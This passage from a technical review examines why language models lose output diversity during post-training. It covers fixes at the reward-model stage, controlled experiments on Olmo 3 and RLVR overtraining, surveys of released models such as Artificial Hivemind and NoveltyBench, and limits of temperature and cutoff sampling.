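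Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) address hidden context by learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution can show that people disagree about an answer, which an average would hide. But the developer still has to decide what to do with such an answer, and the distribution alone does not identify which users would want it.

### When the candidate answers are too alike

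Raters can't express a preference for a religious reply if every candidate they see is secular. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated how often this kind of gap occurs. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each: two expressing opposite values, one balanced answer and one default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. They analyzed two contrasts from research on world values: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus survival, which here means an emphasis on economic and physical security.

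People's choices varied widely in every country, and the averages clustered around the balanced position. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the values in the answers. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, a region that contained only 41% of people's scores.

The survey probably overstates how much more people vary than models. If the prompts were split evenly between the two contrasts, each person's score on a contrast averages about seven choices, while each model's score averages answers to all the prompts. Chance therefore spreads people's scores more widely, but it does not explain why the models are all on one side.

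Developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling a model several times independently. On average, 15% of sets of four candidates sampled this way contained an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Changing the temperature did not reliably help, since more random wording does not necessarily express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values in a single output. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the figures to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction did not name any of the values.

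The researchers also tested how this affects training. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and built three versions of the dataset. The first had candidate responses sampled independently from a single model, the second had PRISM's original candidates from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated candidates from a single model. A GPT-4o judge picked the candidate that best expressed a chosen set of values, such as traditional values. The researchers then tuned two Llama models on these choices, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

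When candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 models, the tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the original models only about half the time, close to chance. With negatively correlated candidates, the figure rose to about 70% to 90%. The same judge made the choices in all three versions, so the failure can be attributed to the candidates, which a survey alone could not have shown. But the judge also scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people preferred the new answers. It also didn't measure variety. Each model learned to favour one value, and its answers could be repetitive whether that value was traditional or secular.

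Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree. A developer who trains one reward model on the pooled comparisons would still lose that information.

### Grouping near-equal scores into ties

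Viswanathan and colleagues propose a fix that works on existing reward models. They score each answer several times, each time with a small random part of the reward model switched off, and use the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then group answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of one another, and give every answer in a group the same whole-number reward, based on the group's rank.

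The mathematical model assumes that answers fall into a few classes, that answers within a class are equally good, and that errors in the scores are always smaller than half the gap between classes. Under these assumptions, thresholds midway between the classes remove every false difference between equally good answers without confusing good answers with bad ones. With real reward models the classes are unknown, so the method has to estimate the boundaries. The table gives its results on the RewardBench 2 prompts, in percent.

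| Reward model | Good–bad pairs separated: before → after | Equal pairs scored as equal: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 |

For both Skywork models, about half of the equal pairs still get different scores. GRM improves the most on equal pairs, but its ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones also declines the most.

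Viswanathan and colleagues showed in a training experiment why small false differences in reward scores matter. They built a reward model from comparisons of which 80% favoured following instructions and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores began to hedge excessively, and its accuracy eventually fell. Grouping the scores limited both effects. A small bonus for typical text might accumulate during training in the same way, and grouping could remove it.

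They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four reward models at two penalty strengths, and tested the resulting models on mathematics and instruction-following. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. They report no significant losses, although in one setting the average score fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs failed. The tests measured whether single answers were correct, so they do not show whether grouping preserves variety.

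Grouping answers by score and giving each group a single reward should help in theory, because the target distribution keeps the reference model's ratio between tied answers. But the method treats small real differences the same way as small false ones. Two answers with nearly equal scores can also land in different groups and get rewards a full point apart. Nor does grouping recover hidden context, because an answer that half the raters love and half dislike may share a group with one that everyone finds mediocre.

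### Letting raters reject every answer

Ordinary comparisons show which answer is better, but not whether either is good. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so two excellent metaphors and two terrible ones can get the same pair of scores. Economists who model consumer choice deal with this by including an outside option, which lets people buy nothing. The equivalent for raters is a button for "none is acceptable". If that option has a fixed score of zero, then

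P(a rater chooses answer i) = e^(r_i) / (1 + Σ e^(r_j)),

where the sum covers all the answers on offer. Suppose 45% of raters choose each of two answers and 10% reject both. Each answer's score is ln(0.45/0.10), or about 1.5. If 10% choose each answer and 80% reject both, the scores are about −2.1. Ordinary comparisons would record a tie in both cases.

Adding the option does not by itself change how a model divides its probability among good answers. Raising every score for a prompt by the same amount leaves the target distribution unchanged, because Z cancels the increase. To make use of the option, a developer could give a reward of 1 to every answer with a score above zero, which means that more than half of raters would accept it if it were the only answer offered. All twenty good metaphors would then get the same reward, and a weak KL penalty would no longer magnify small differences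 in their scores.

The drawback is that a barely acceptable answer earns as much as an excellent one. Hidden context also remains a problem, since a reply that 40% of people love and the rest reject would earn nothing. And if raters reject unusual answers because they are unfamiliar, typicality bias still affects which answers count as acceptable.

### Writing rubrics from strong and varied answers

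A rubric gives an answer points for each criterion it meets, so very different answers can earn the same total. This depends on where the criteria come from. Someone who writes a rubric from a single excellent poem about the sea may include incidental features, such as a ship or a rhyme scheme, and training would then teach the model to reproduce them in other poems. Comparing several excellent but different poems makes it easier to see what they share, such as precise imagery.

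The sample answers need to be strong as well as varied. Criteria that separate good poems from bad ones may not distinguish an excellent poem from an adequate one. When the penalty is weak, training moves most of the probability to the answers at the top of the scale, so mistakes in the rubric do the most damage there.

But a criterion that only some of the best answers meet breaks the tie between them. With ten equally weighted criteria and a maximum reward of 1, meeting one more criterion adds 0.1, which is enough to decide the outcome when the penalty is as weak as β = 0.01. A criterion that only one approach can meet, such as "compares time to something that flows", would then eliminate the other approaches almost completely. The moral-dilemma experiment may have had this problem. Developers can check for it before training by scoring strong answers of several kinds and seeing whether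 one kind consistently gets more points.

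## Controlled training experiments: where diversity is lost

To find out which stage of training makes a model repetitive, researchers have to measure the diversity of its outputs before and after each stage, using the same prompts and sampling settings. Comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of the stages. The theory of reward maximisation predicts that diversity will fall during preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Experiments have found such declines, but in the most detailed one, the largest drop came during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward.

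### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They tuned LLaMA 7B, a model trained only to predict web text, to summarise Reddit posts. They first trained a supervised version on about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries. To make an RLHF version, they trained the supervised one further with PPO, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons and a KL penalty with β at 0.05. They also tested best-of-16, in which the supervised model writes sixteen summaries and the reward model picks one. This method uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps to separate the effects of the two.

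To measure how much outputs vary for the same prompt, Kirk and colleagues sampled sixteen summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the supervised model's, both in wording (distinct n-grams, adjusted for length) and in mean embedding distance. The two models did not differ meaningfully in how often sentences from different summaries contradicted one another.

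They then took one summary of each post and measured variety across the 500 posts. The RLHF model was only slightly less varied than the supervised model. Best-of-16 was at least as varied as the supervised model in wording and embedding distance, so the reward model alone does not explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues report best-of-16 only across posts, so we don't know how similar its summaries of a single post are. There is reason to expect a milder effect than with RLHF, because an answer can win only if it appears among the sixteen. Best-of-16 can therefore make an answer at most sixteen times as likely as before, while PPO has no such limit.

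Strengthening the KL penalty lowered both performance and the variety of answers to the same prompt. The target distribution implies the opposite, since a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied supervised version. Perhaps the trained models had not reached their targets, but Kirk and colleagues do not establish the cause. They also compared instruction-following models from another project, AlpacaFarm, and saw no meaningful difference in variety between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They suspect their measures work poorly on longer answers.

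A model's lack of diversity can also carry over to what people write with it. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, asked people to write essays of about 300 words on ten questions, such as which things students learn at school matter most. Some wrote alone, while others could accept, edit or reject suggestions from GPT-3, a base model, or from InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. Padmakumar and He found a statistically significant loss of diversity among essays written with InstructGPT but not among those written with GPT-3, so sharing an assistant was not enough to make the essays detectably more alike. But InstructGPT had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

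### The Olmo 3 experiment

Kirk and colleagues started measuring after supervised fine-tuning, so their results do not show how much diversity is lost in that stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured diversity at every stage, starting with the base model. The study used Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The thirteen versions tested all have 7 billion parameters and come from the same base model.

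Three of them are Think models, which reason step by step before answering. They were trained with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Another three are Instruct models, which answer directly. They went through the same kinds of stages, but their supervised examples came from a broader set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The remaining six, called RL-Zero, were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

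Each model wrote sixteen answers per prompt on fifteen tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure of diversity was mean embedding distance, which Su and colleagues advise against. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

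| Training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The −38 figure compares the Instruct model with the base model, but Instruct fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The second round of supervised fine-tuning therefore increased variety, from 38% of the base level to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety when the examples came from two teachers and restored some of it when they came from more sources.

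DPO also had different effects in the two lines. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the Think model had little variety left to lose, so its preferred and rejected answers were similar and the updates were small. However, the pairs also differed, since the Instruct set included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Reinforcement learning had small effects on average. About half of the Instruct loss at that stage came from GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, where reinforcement learning removed 37 points after DPO had added 21.

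The base model's sixteen answers amounted to about 3.4 different ones by the Vendi score, and the finished models' answers to about 1.8. Wording often became more varied at the same time. In the Think line, the length-adjusted n-gram score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the lost variety was probably bad writing, since an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

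Most of the RL-Zero models learned little, and training that barely changes a model will also preserve its variety, so the RL-Zero result is weaker evidence than it seems that rewards do little harm. On GSM8K, these models solved 50% to 61% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. The main exception was a version trained for longer on code, which solved about two thirds of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, while the base model solved fewer than a fifth. The mean distance among all its answers stayed near the base level. Among correct programs, the mean distance was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model, although a measure of program structure hardly changed.

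Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this did not restore variety on any task, and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and not in the format. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, mean distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became worse, with the judge preferring them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%.

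### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. On tasks with automatic checks, Karouzos and colleagues measured the mean distance among all sixteen answers and among only the correct ones. If both distances fall by the same amount, the correct answers have become more alike, but if only the first falls, training has just removed errors.

IFEval, for example, tests whether answers obey checkable instructions about format. Between the base model and the finished Instruct model, distance fell by 0.195 among all answers and by 0.178 among correct ones. By this calculation, 91% of the loss (0.178/0.195) was genuine narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues state 83% in their text but do not show their calculation. The table compares their stated shares with shares calculated from their published distances for the finished Instruct model.

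| Task | All answers: base → Instruct | Correct answers: base → Instruct | Genuine narrowing, as stated | Genuine narrowing, from the distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 83% | 91% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 57–64% for all mathematics | 65% |
| MBPP (programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | Under 10% | 10% |

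For the finished Think model, the share of the loss due to genuine narrowing, calculated from the distances, is 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. The discrepancy between the two calculations matters most for MBPP, where it determines whether most of the loss was genuine narrowing or the removal of errors. On either calculation, IFEval has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest. This makes sense because an instruction about format leaves the content open, while most of the base model's HumanEval programs were wrong.

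Even the shares calculated from the distances are approximate, because the second measurement includes only problems that a model solved at least twice. A more accurate model is therefore measured on a larger and probably harder set of problems than the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that this narrowing also makes majority voting less useful. On GSM8K, voting over sixteen answers raised the base model's score from 56% to 80%, but the Think model, which had little room to improve, rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%. They also compare two models that each solve about 49% of algebra problems. The model whose correct answers were twice as far apart gained 15 points from voting, while the other gained 7. But differences among correct answers are unlikely to be the direct cause of the larger gain, because the gain from voting depends on how widely the wrong final values scatter, which Althoubi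 measured.

### How much the fine-tuning data explain

In the Think line, the largest drop in variety came while the model was only imitating examples, not during DPO or reinforcement learning. This suggests that maximising a reward was not the main cause. A model that accurately copies two similar teachers will produce about as little variety as they do. If this explains the drop, more varied examples would help at that stage, and a better reward would make little difference.

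Rewards may still be indirectly responsible. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so its examples may pass on a narrowness that rewards produced in it. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure how varied the teachers' own outputs were, so their results don't show how much of the Think model's loss came from copying them. The two lines also finished at almost the same level, 38% and 34%. The data seem to have affected when diversity was lost more than how much was lost in the end, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader examples alone may not raise the final level.

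All these results come from one model family at one size. The Think and Instruct lines differed in their teachers, subject matter, answer format and starting model, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having more teachers. To measure that effect, researchers could fine-tune copies of the base model on sets of examples that differ only in the number of teachers.

Karouzos and colleagues also sampled all the answers at temperature 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. At the recommended settings, the base model's mean distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the low temperature did not create the gap between the base and tuned models. It may have widened the gap, because low temperatures affect uneven choices more. Temperature 0.6 leaves a 50/50 split between two tokens unchanged but turns a 90/10 split into 97.5/2.5. Karouzos and colleagues did not test the tuned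 models at the recommended settings.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

The effect of varied examples is clearer in experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on answers from many people. They report a collision ratio, the chance that two of the model's answers match divided by the chance that two human answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices as people do.

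The experiment used four small models already tuned to follow instructions. Each answered survey questions as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the four gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could make a model's output more uniform. One Qwen model started close to the human level, but its ratio rose to 2.2 on an American survey and came back down only with more examples.

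Fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied. Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. Models that started from random settings and saw the fewest examples were more varied than the language.

The same imperfect model can be too varied for one target and too uniform for another. Suppose a model gives two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%, so two draws match 58% of the time. If people split 90/10, their answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio is 0.71. The model is too varied because it has not fully learned which answer is the favourite. If people split 50/50, their answers match half the time, so the ratio is 1.16 and the model is too uniform. Small samples often cause this second error, because chance makes one of two equally common answers look like the favourite.

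In a programming test, even before this fine-tuning, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The median ratios of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human programs moved all four towards 1. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been errors, since the human programs had all passed their tests while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

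Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two matching chances differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the chances differ by at most 0.1. A model that fits its examples closely enough must therefore have nearly the right variety. The guarantee is weak for long answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens and the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1.

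### Default answers and answers on request

All of these tests record what a model does by default. A model that never gives an answer in sixteen attempts may still give it when a user asks for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) examined in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* whether training on one point of view also damages a model's ability to express others on request. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models to always prefer one side, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics left out of the training.

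The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data, as expected given that every training example favoured that side. More worryingly, under all three methods the models gradually stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. With DPO and RLHF, this was worse when the KL penalty was weaker.

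To find out whether the models were refusing or no longer understood the request, Dierking and colleagues asked them which of two answers expressed a given view. The models' ability to recognise the right answer declined along with their ability to give it. When the final Llama models were fine-tuned on recognition questions alone, both abilities rose from near zero to more than 90%, and the models largely kept their trained default. Some of this recovery may have been transfer, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording. Still, its speed suggests that the earlier training had made the other view hard to elicit but had not erased it.

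The decline came later when models answered in their own words than when they answered multiple-choice questions. Some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it. Multiple-choice tests may therefore overstate how much a model has lost.

### Overtraining with verifiable rewards

The length of training also matters. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The model went through the problems twenty times, making eight attempts at each problem per pass. The table gives average scores on two harder tests not used in training.

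| Point in training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last fifteen passes barely changed the success rate of single attempts but lowered coverage. Chen and colleagues attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%. At that rate, the chance that all 256 attempts fail is about one in 700 trillion, so further training on the problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already favours.

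The estimate is rough because one success in eight attempts may be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 72%. Still, an experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the general claim. Updating the model only on problems it failed in all eight attempts raised its pass@256 above the original model's on harder tests, while updating only on problems it solved more often tended to lower it. The model trained on the failed problems learned only from wrong attempts, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, so the result doesn't show whether the choice of problems or the absence of positive rewards mattered more.

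Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The total number of problems a model can solve can therefore fall even when it gains new abilities.

Stopping training early avoided part of the drop in pass@256. With Zhu and colleagues' weighted method, pass@256 on the MinervaMath test was 79.4% after five training passes and 77.9% after twenty, compared with 80.9% for the original model. However, stopping early also lowered pass@1, from 38.9% to 36.0%. Pass@256 alone does not show whether the model used fewer methods on the problems it could still solve.

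### Why the studies point to different stages

| Study | Starting model | How the researchers measured variety | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Supervised model trained on human summaries | 16 answers at temperature 1; wording and embedding distance | RLHF |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Base model | 16 answers at temperature 0.6; embedding distance | Supervised fine-tuning on two teachers' answers |
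| Skobelev and colleagues, surveys | Instruction-tuned models | Chance of matching answers, compared with people | Already present in three of four models; fine-tuning on human answers reversed it |
| Dierking and colleagues | Three models from different families | Choice between two options, with and without instructions | One-sided training by any method |
| Chen and colleagues | Base model specialised in mathematics | Coverage in up to 256 attempts at temperature 0.6 | Later passes of reinforcement learning |

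Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF greatly reduced diversity, while Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO reduced it only slightly in the Think line. These findings could both hold if preference tuning mostly removes the variety that remains after supervised training. Kirk and colleagues' summarisation model, which lost considerable variety in RLHF, had learned from human examples, while the AlpacaFarm models, which showed no meaningful difference, had learned from the answers of a single OpenAI model. In Olmo 3, DPO removed more variety from the Instruct model than from the Think model, and the Instruct model had more variety before DPO. This explanation is tentative because Kirk and colleagues doubted their measures on the AlpacaFarm models, and no one has varied the supervised data while keeping the preference tuning the same.

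The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's embedding distance, while Chen and colleagues' model lost coverage under similar training. Part of the difference may come from the measures, because an average distance over sixteen answers can miss the loss of rare solutions. Suppose a problem has one workable method, which the model uses in 1% of its attempts. If training eliminates that method, pass@256 on the problem falls from 92% to zero, but the mean distance among answers hardly changes because only about 2% of pairs included the method.

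In GX-Chen and colleagues' one-or-two number task, reinforcement learning alone made a model stop giving one of two equally rewarded answers, so the supervised data cannot be the only cause of lost variety.

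## Tests of released models: how similar their answers are

The controlled experiments used small models that researchers could train or inspect at each stage. To measure how varied the answers of widely used models are, researchers have to sample from the released versions. In the best-known survey of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat 50 times. The temperature was 1 and top-p was 0.9, which means each token was drawn from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

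Jiang and colleagues converted the answers to embeddings and averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers that one model gave to the same request. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 44%. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the two answers came from different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. Two Qwen models asked for a motto about success and wealth both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which have different developers, also shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

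### A stricter comparison

Two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and some vocabulary, so they will look similar next to answers to a different request. In their September 2026 reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues made the comparison harder by using answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used original answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the models. They identified different ideas in two ways, by having an AI model label them and by clustering the embeddings.

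| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Almost none | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (AI labels, 15 requests) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters (50 requests) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |

A similarity of 0.71 between two models is therefore what we would expect if their answers never shared an idea. The averages above 0.8 within single models are harder to explain without shared ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that similarity exceeds 0.8 two to three times as often for ordinary pairs of answers to one request as for pairs with different ideas, and they accept that some real convergence remains.

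That estimate is rough. It relies on a 61.2% figure that Jiang and colleagues describe as a share of answer pairs, but the chart behind it appears to show the share of requests whose average similarity exceeds 0.8. The stricter baseline also comes from models' own answers. If models share a style that makes different ideas look alike, human answers with different ideas might score lower. Neither team compared the models' answers with human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from crowd workers but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

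Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written at least one of them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if each model's answers were unlike every other model's. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models overlap but are far from interchangeable.

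### One dominant metaphor

The survey's most famous example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had an AI model label what each answer compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a thief in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. In the original data, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

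So the second cluster was mostly an effect of the plot, but correcting for this doesn't make the models' answers look much more varied. Among the newer models' answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86.

Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, silence and the internet. Even with all fifteen models pooled, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that the AI model could classify, and the effective number of ideas averaged 3.3. People might also compare time to a river very often, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus.

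### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, avoids similarity thresholds by counting different answers. Its classifier was trained on 1,100 pairs of answers that people had labeled equivalent or different, and it matches human labels on 79% of new pairs. A program goes through a model's answers in order and keeps each one that the classifier labels different from all those already kept. A reward model then rates the quality of the kept answers, and later ones count for less because users lose patience. The benchmark also has a human baseline, which the Hivemind survey lacks. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites NoveltyBench as evidence that even frontier models are substantially less diverse than people.

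Liu, Xu and colleagues (*No Single Best Model for Diversity*, 2026) applied the same classifier and reward model to newer models. They asked each model to list every answer it could, and repeated the request until they had 50 answers per prompt. To calculate a coverage score, they added up the quality ratings of the different answers and divided the sum by the total for 50 different, perfect answers.

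| Model | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality (1–10) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 5.0 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 4.7 | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7 | 4.4 | 19.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.8 | 2.4 | 9.7% |

OLMo 2 1B, a tiny model, had the highest coverage of the 23 models tested because it gave many different mediocre answers. Few users would prefer its list to Claude's. Small size doesn't guarantee variety, since the Llama model of the same size gave less varied answers.

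### Repeated character names

Names are easier to compare than ideas, because no one has to judge whether two of them are the same. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. For each model, they calculated the chance that two randomly chosen characters had the same name. The average was 7.3%, equivalent to an effective number of about 14 names. A model's favourite name typically belonged to more than a fifth of its characters. In the French stories, 16.6% of named characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the French register. (Novelists don't name characters in proportion to births, so the register is only a loose human baseline.)

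Telling the models to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid removed most of the repetition, cutting the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to about 1.6% by Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own figures. They nevertheless conclude that such lists displace the repetition without removing it, because the models began to repeat new names. One Gemma model named 44 characters Hemlock. The names also became stranger, which is a more serious drawback. In English, the share found in a register of real names fell from 52% to 20%.

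The most effective method had the model write a story with placeholders for the names, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each. A program then drew one set using those probabilities. This reduced repetition by 89% on average, and rejecting names that had already become common raised the reduction to 95%. When models filled the placeholders with a single set of names instead, Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models.

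The stories themselves hardly changed, and their average similarity fell by only 0.013 with a milder version of the rejection rule. A model that stops naming its lighthouse keepers Elias may therefore still write about lighthouse keepers. Three readers, including one of the study's authors, compared stories without knowing which method had produced them and showed no significant preference between the strictest version and ordinary output.

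### Counting only good answers

Most of these surveys measure variety among all the answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* reaches a more favourable verdict on preference tuning because it counts only good ones. The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, each specifying a function's input but not what the function should do with it. They sampled 32 programs per task from Llama models at different stages of tuning. A program counted as good if it ran without errors and returned some output on every test input. Two good programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every input, however different their code looked.

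Preference-tuned models wrote less varied code than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but scored higher on variety among good programs. The gain was large for reinforcement learning and not statistically significant for DPO alone. In a second test, an AI judge rated stories for quality and similarity, and preference-tuned models again scored higher when the measure included quality.

When the researchers looked only at the working programs, however, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more. Both findings can be true because tuning also produces many more working programs. Suppose that before tuning, 30% of a model's programs work, and two working programs differ 90% of the time. Suppose that after tuning, 90% work, but two working programs differ only half the time. The chance that two random programs both work and are different then rises from 0.3² × 0.9, or about 8%, to 0.9²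 × 0.5, or about 41%.

If the modes are equally common, these figures correspond to ten good modes before tuning and two afterwards. Which model is more useful depends on how many answers the user can check. Someone who reads two answers is better off with the tuned model, but someone who draws a hundred and filters them automatically would find nine or ten modes with the untuned model and at most two with the tuned one.

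The programming test also sets a very low standard for "good", since a function that ignores its input and returns zero would pass. One of the study's two formulas counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model could raise its score just by producing working programs about half the time instead of occasionally.

### Why temperature and cutoffs recover little

If a model still assigns some probability to unusual good answers, raising the temperature should make them more frequent, but it also makes bad answers more frequent. Suppose the most likely next token has a probability of 90%, nine good alternatives have 1% each, and a thousand bad tokens share the last 1%.

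| Temperature | Favourite | Nine good alternatives | Thousand bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 63% |

Min-p sampling is meant to solve this by dropping every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's. With the fraction at 0.1 and the temperature at 2, it would remove all thousand bad tokens here and keep the nine good ones. But this works only because every good token is more likely than every bad one. If one bad token had started at 2%, no cutoff could exclude it and keep the good alternatives.

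Banayeeanzade and colleagues find that real models often have this problem. They took a model's ranking of possible next tokens, had it continue from each one, and used an AI judge to assess whether the resulting text was acceptable. Many good tokens were far down the ranking, mixed with bad ones. Losses from cutting off the ranking multiply over a text, so a cutoff that keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten steps keeps only about 11% of the good ten-step sequences.

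For the first two steps of each answer, the model could then choose only among tokens that the judge had accepted. Mean embedding distance was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best cutoff method and 0.25 without a filter. The results varied a lot between prompts, but they suggest that good alternatives remain in the model's distribution and that ordinary sampling can't separate them from the bad ones.

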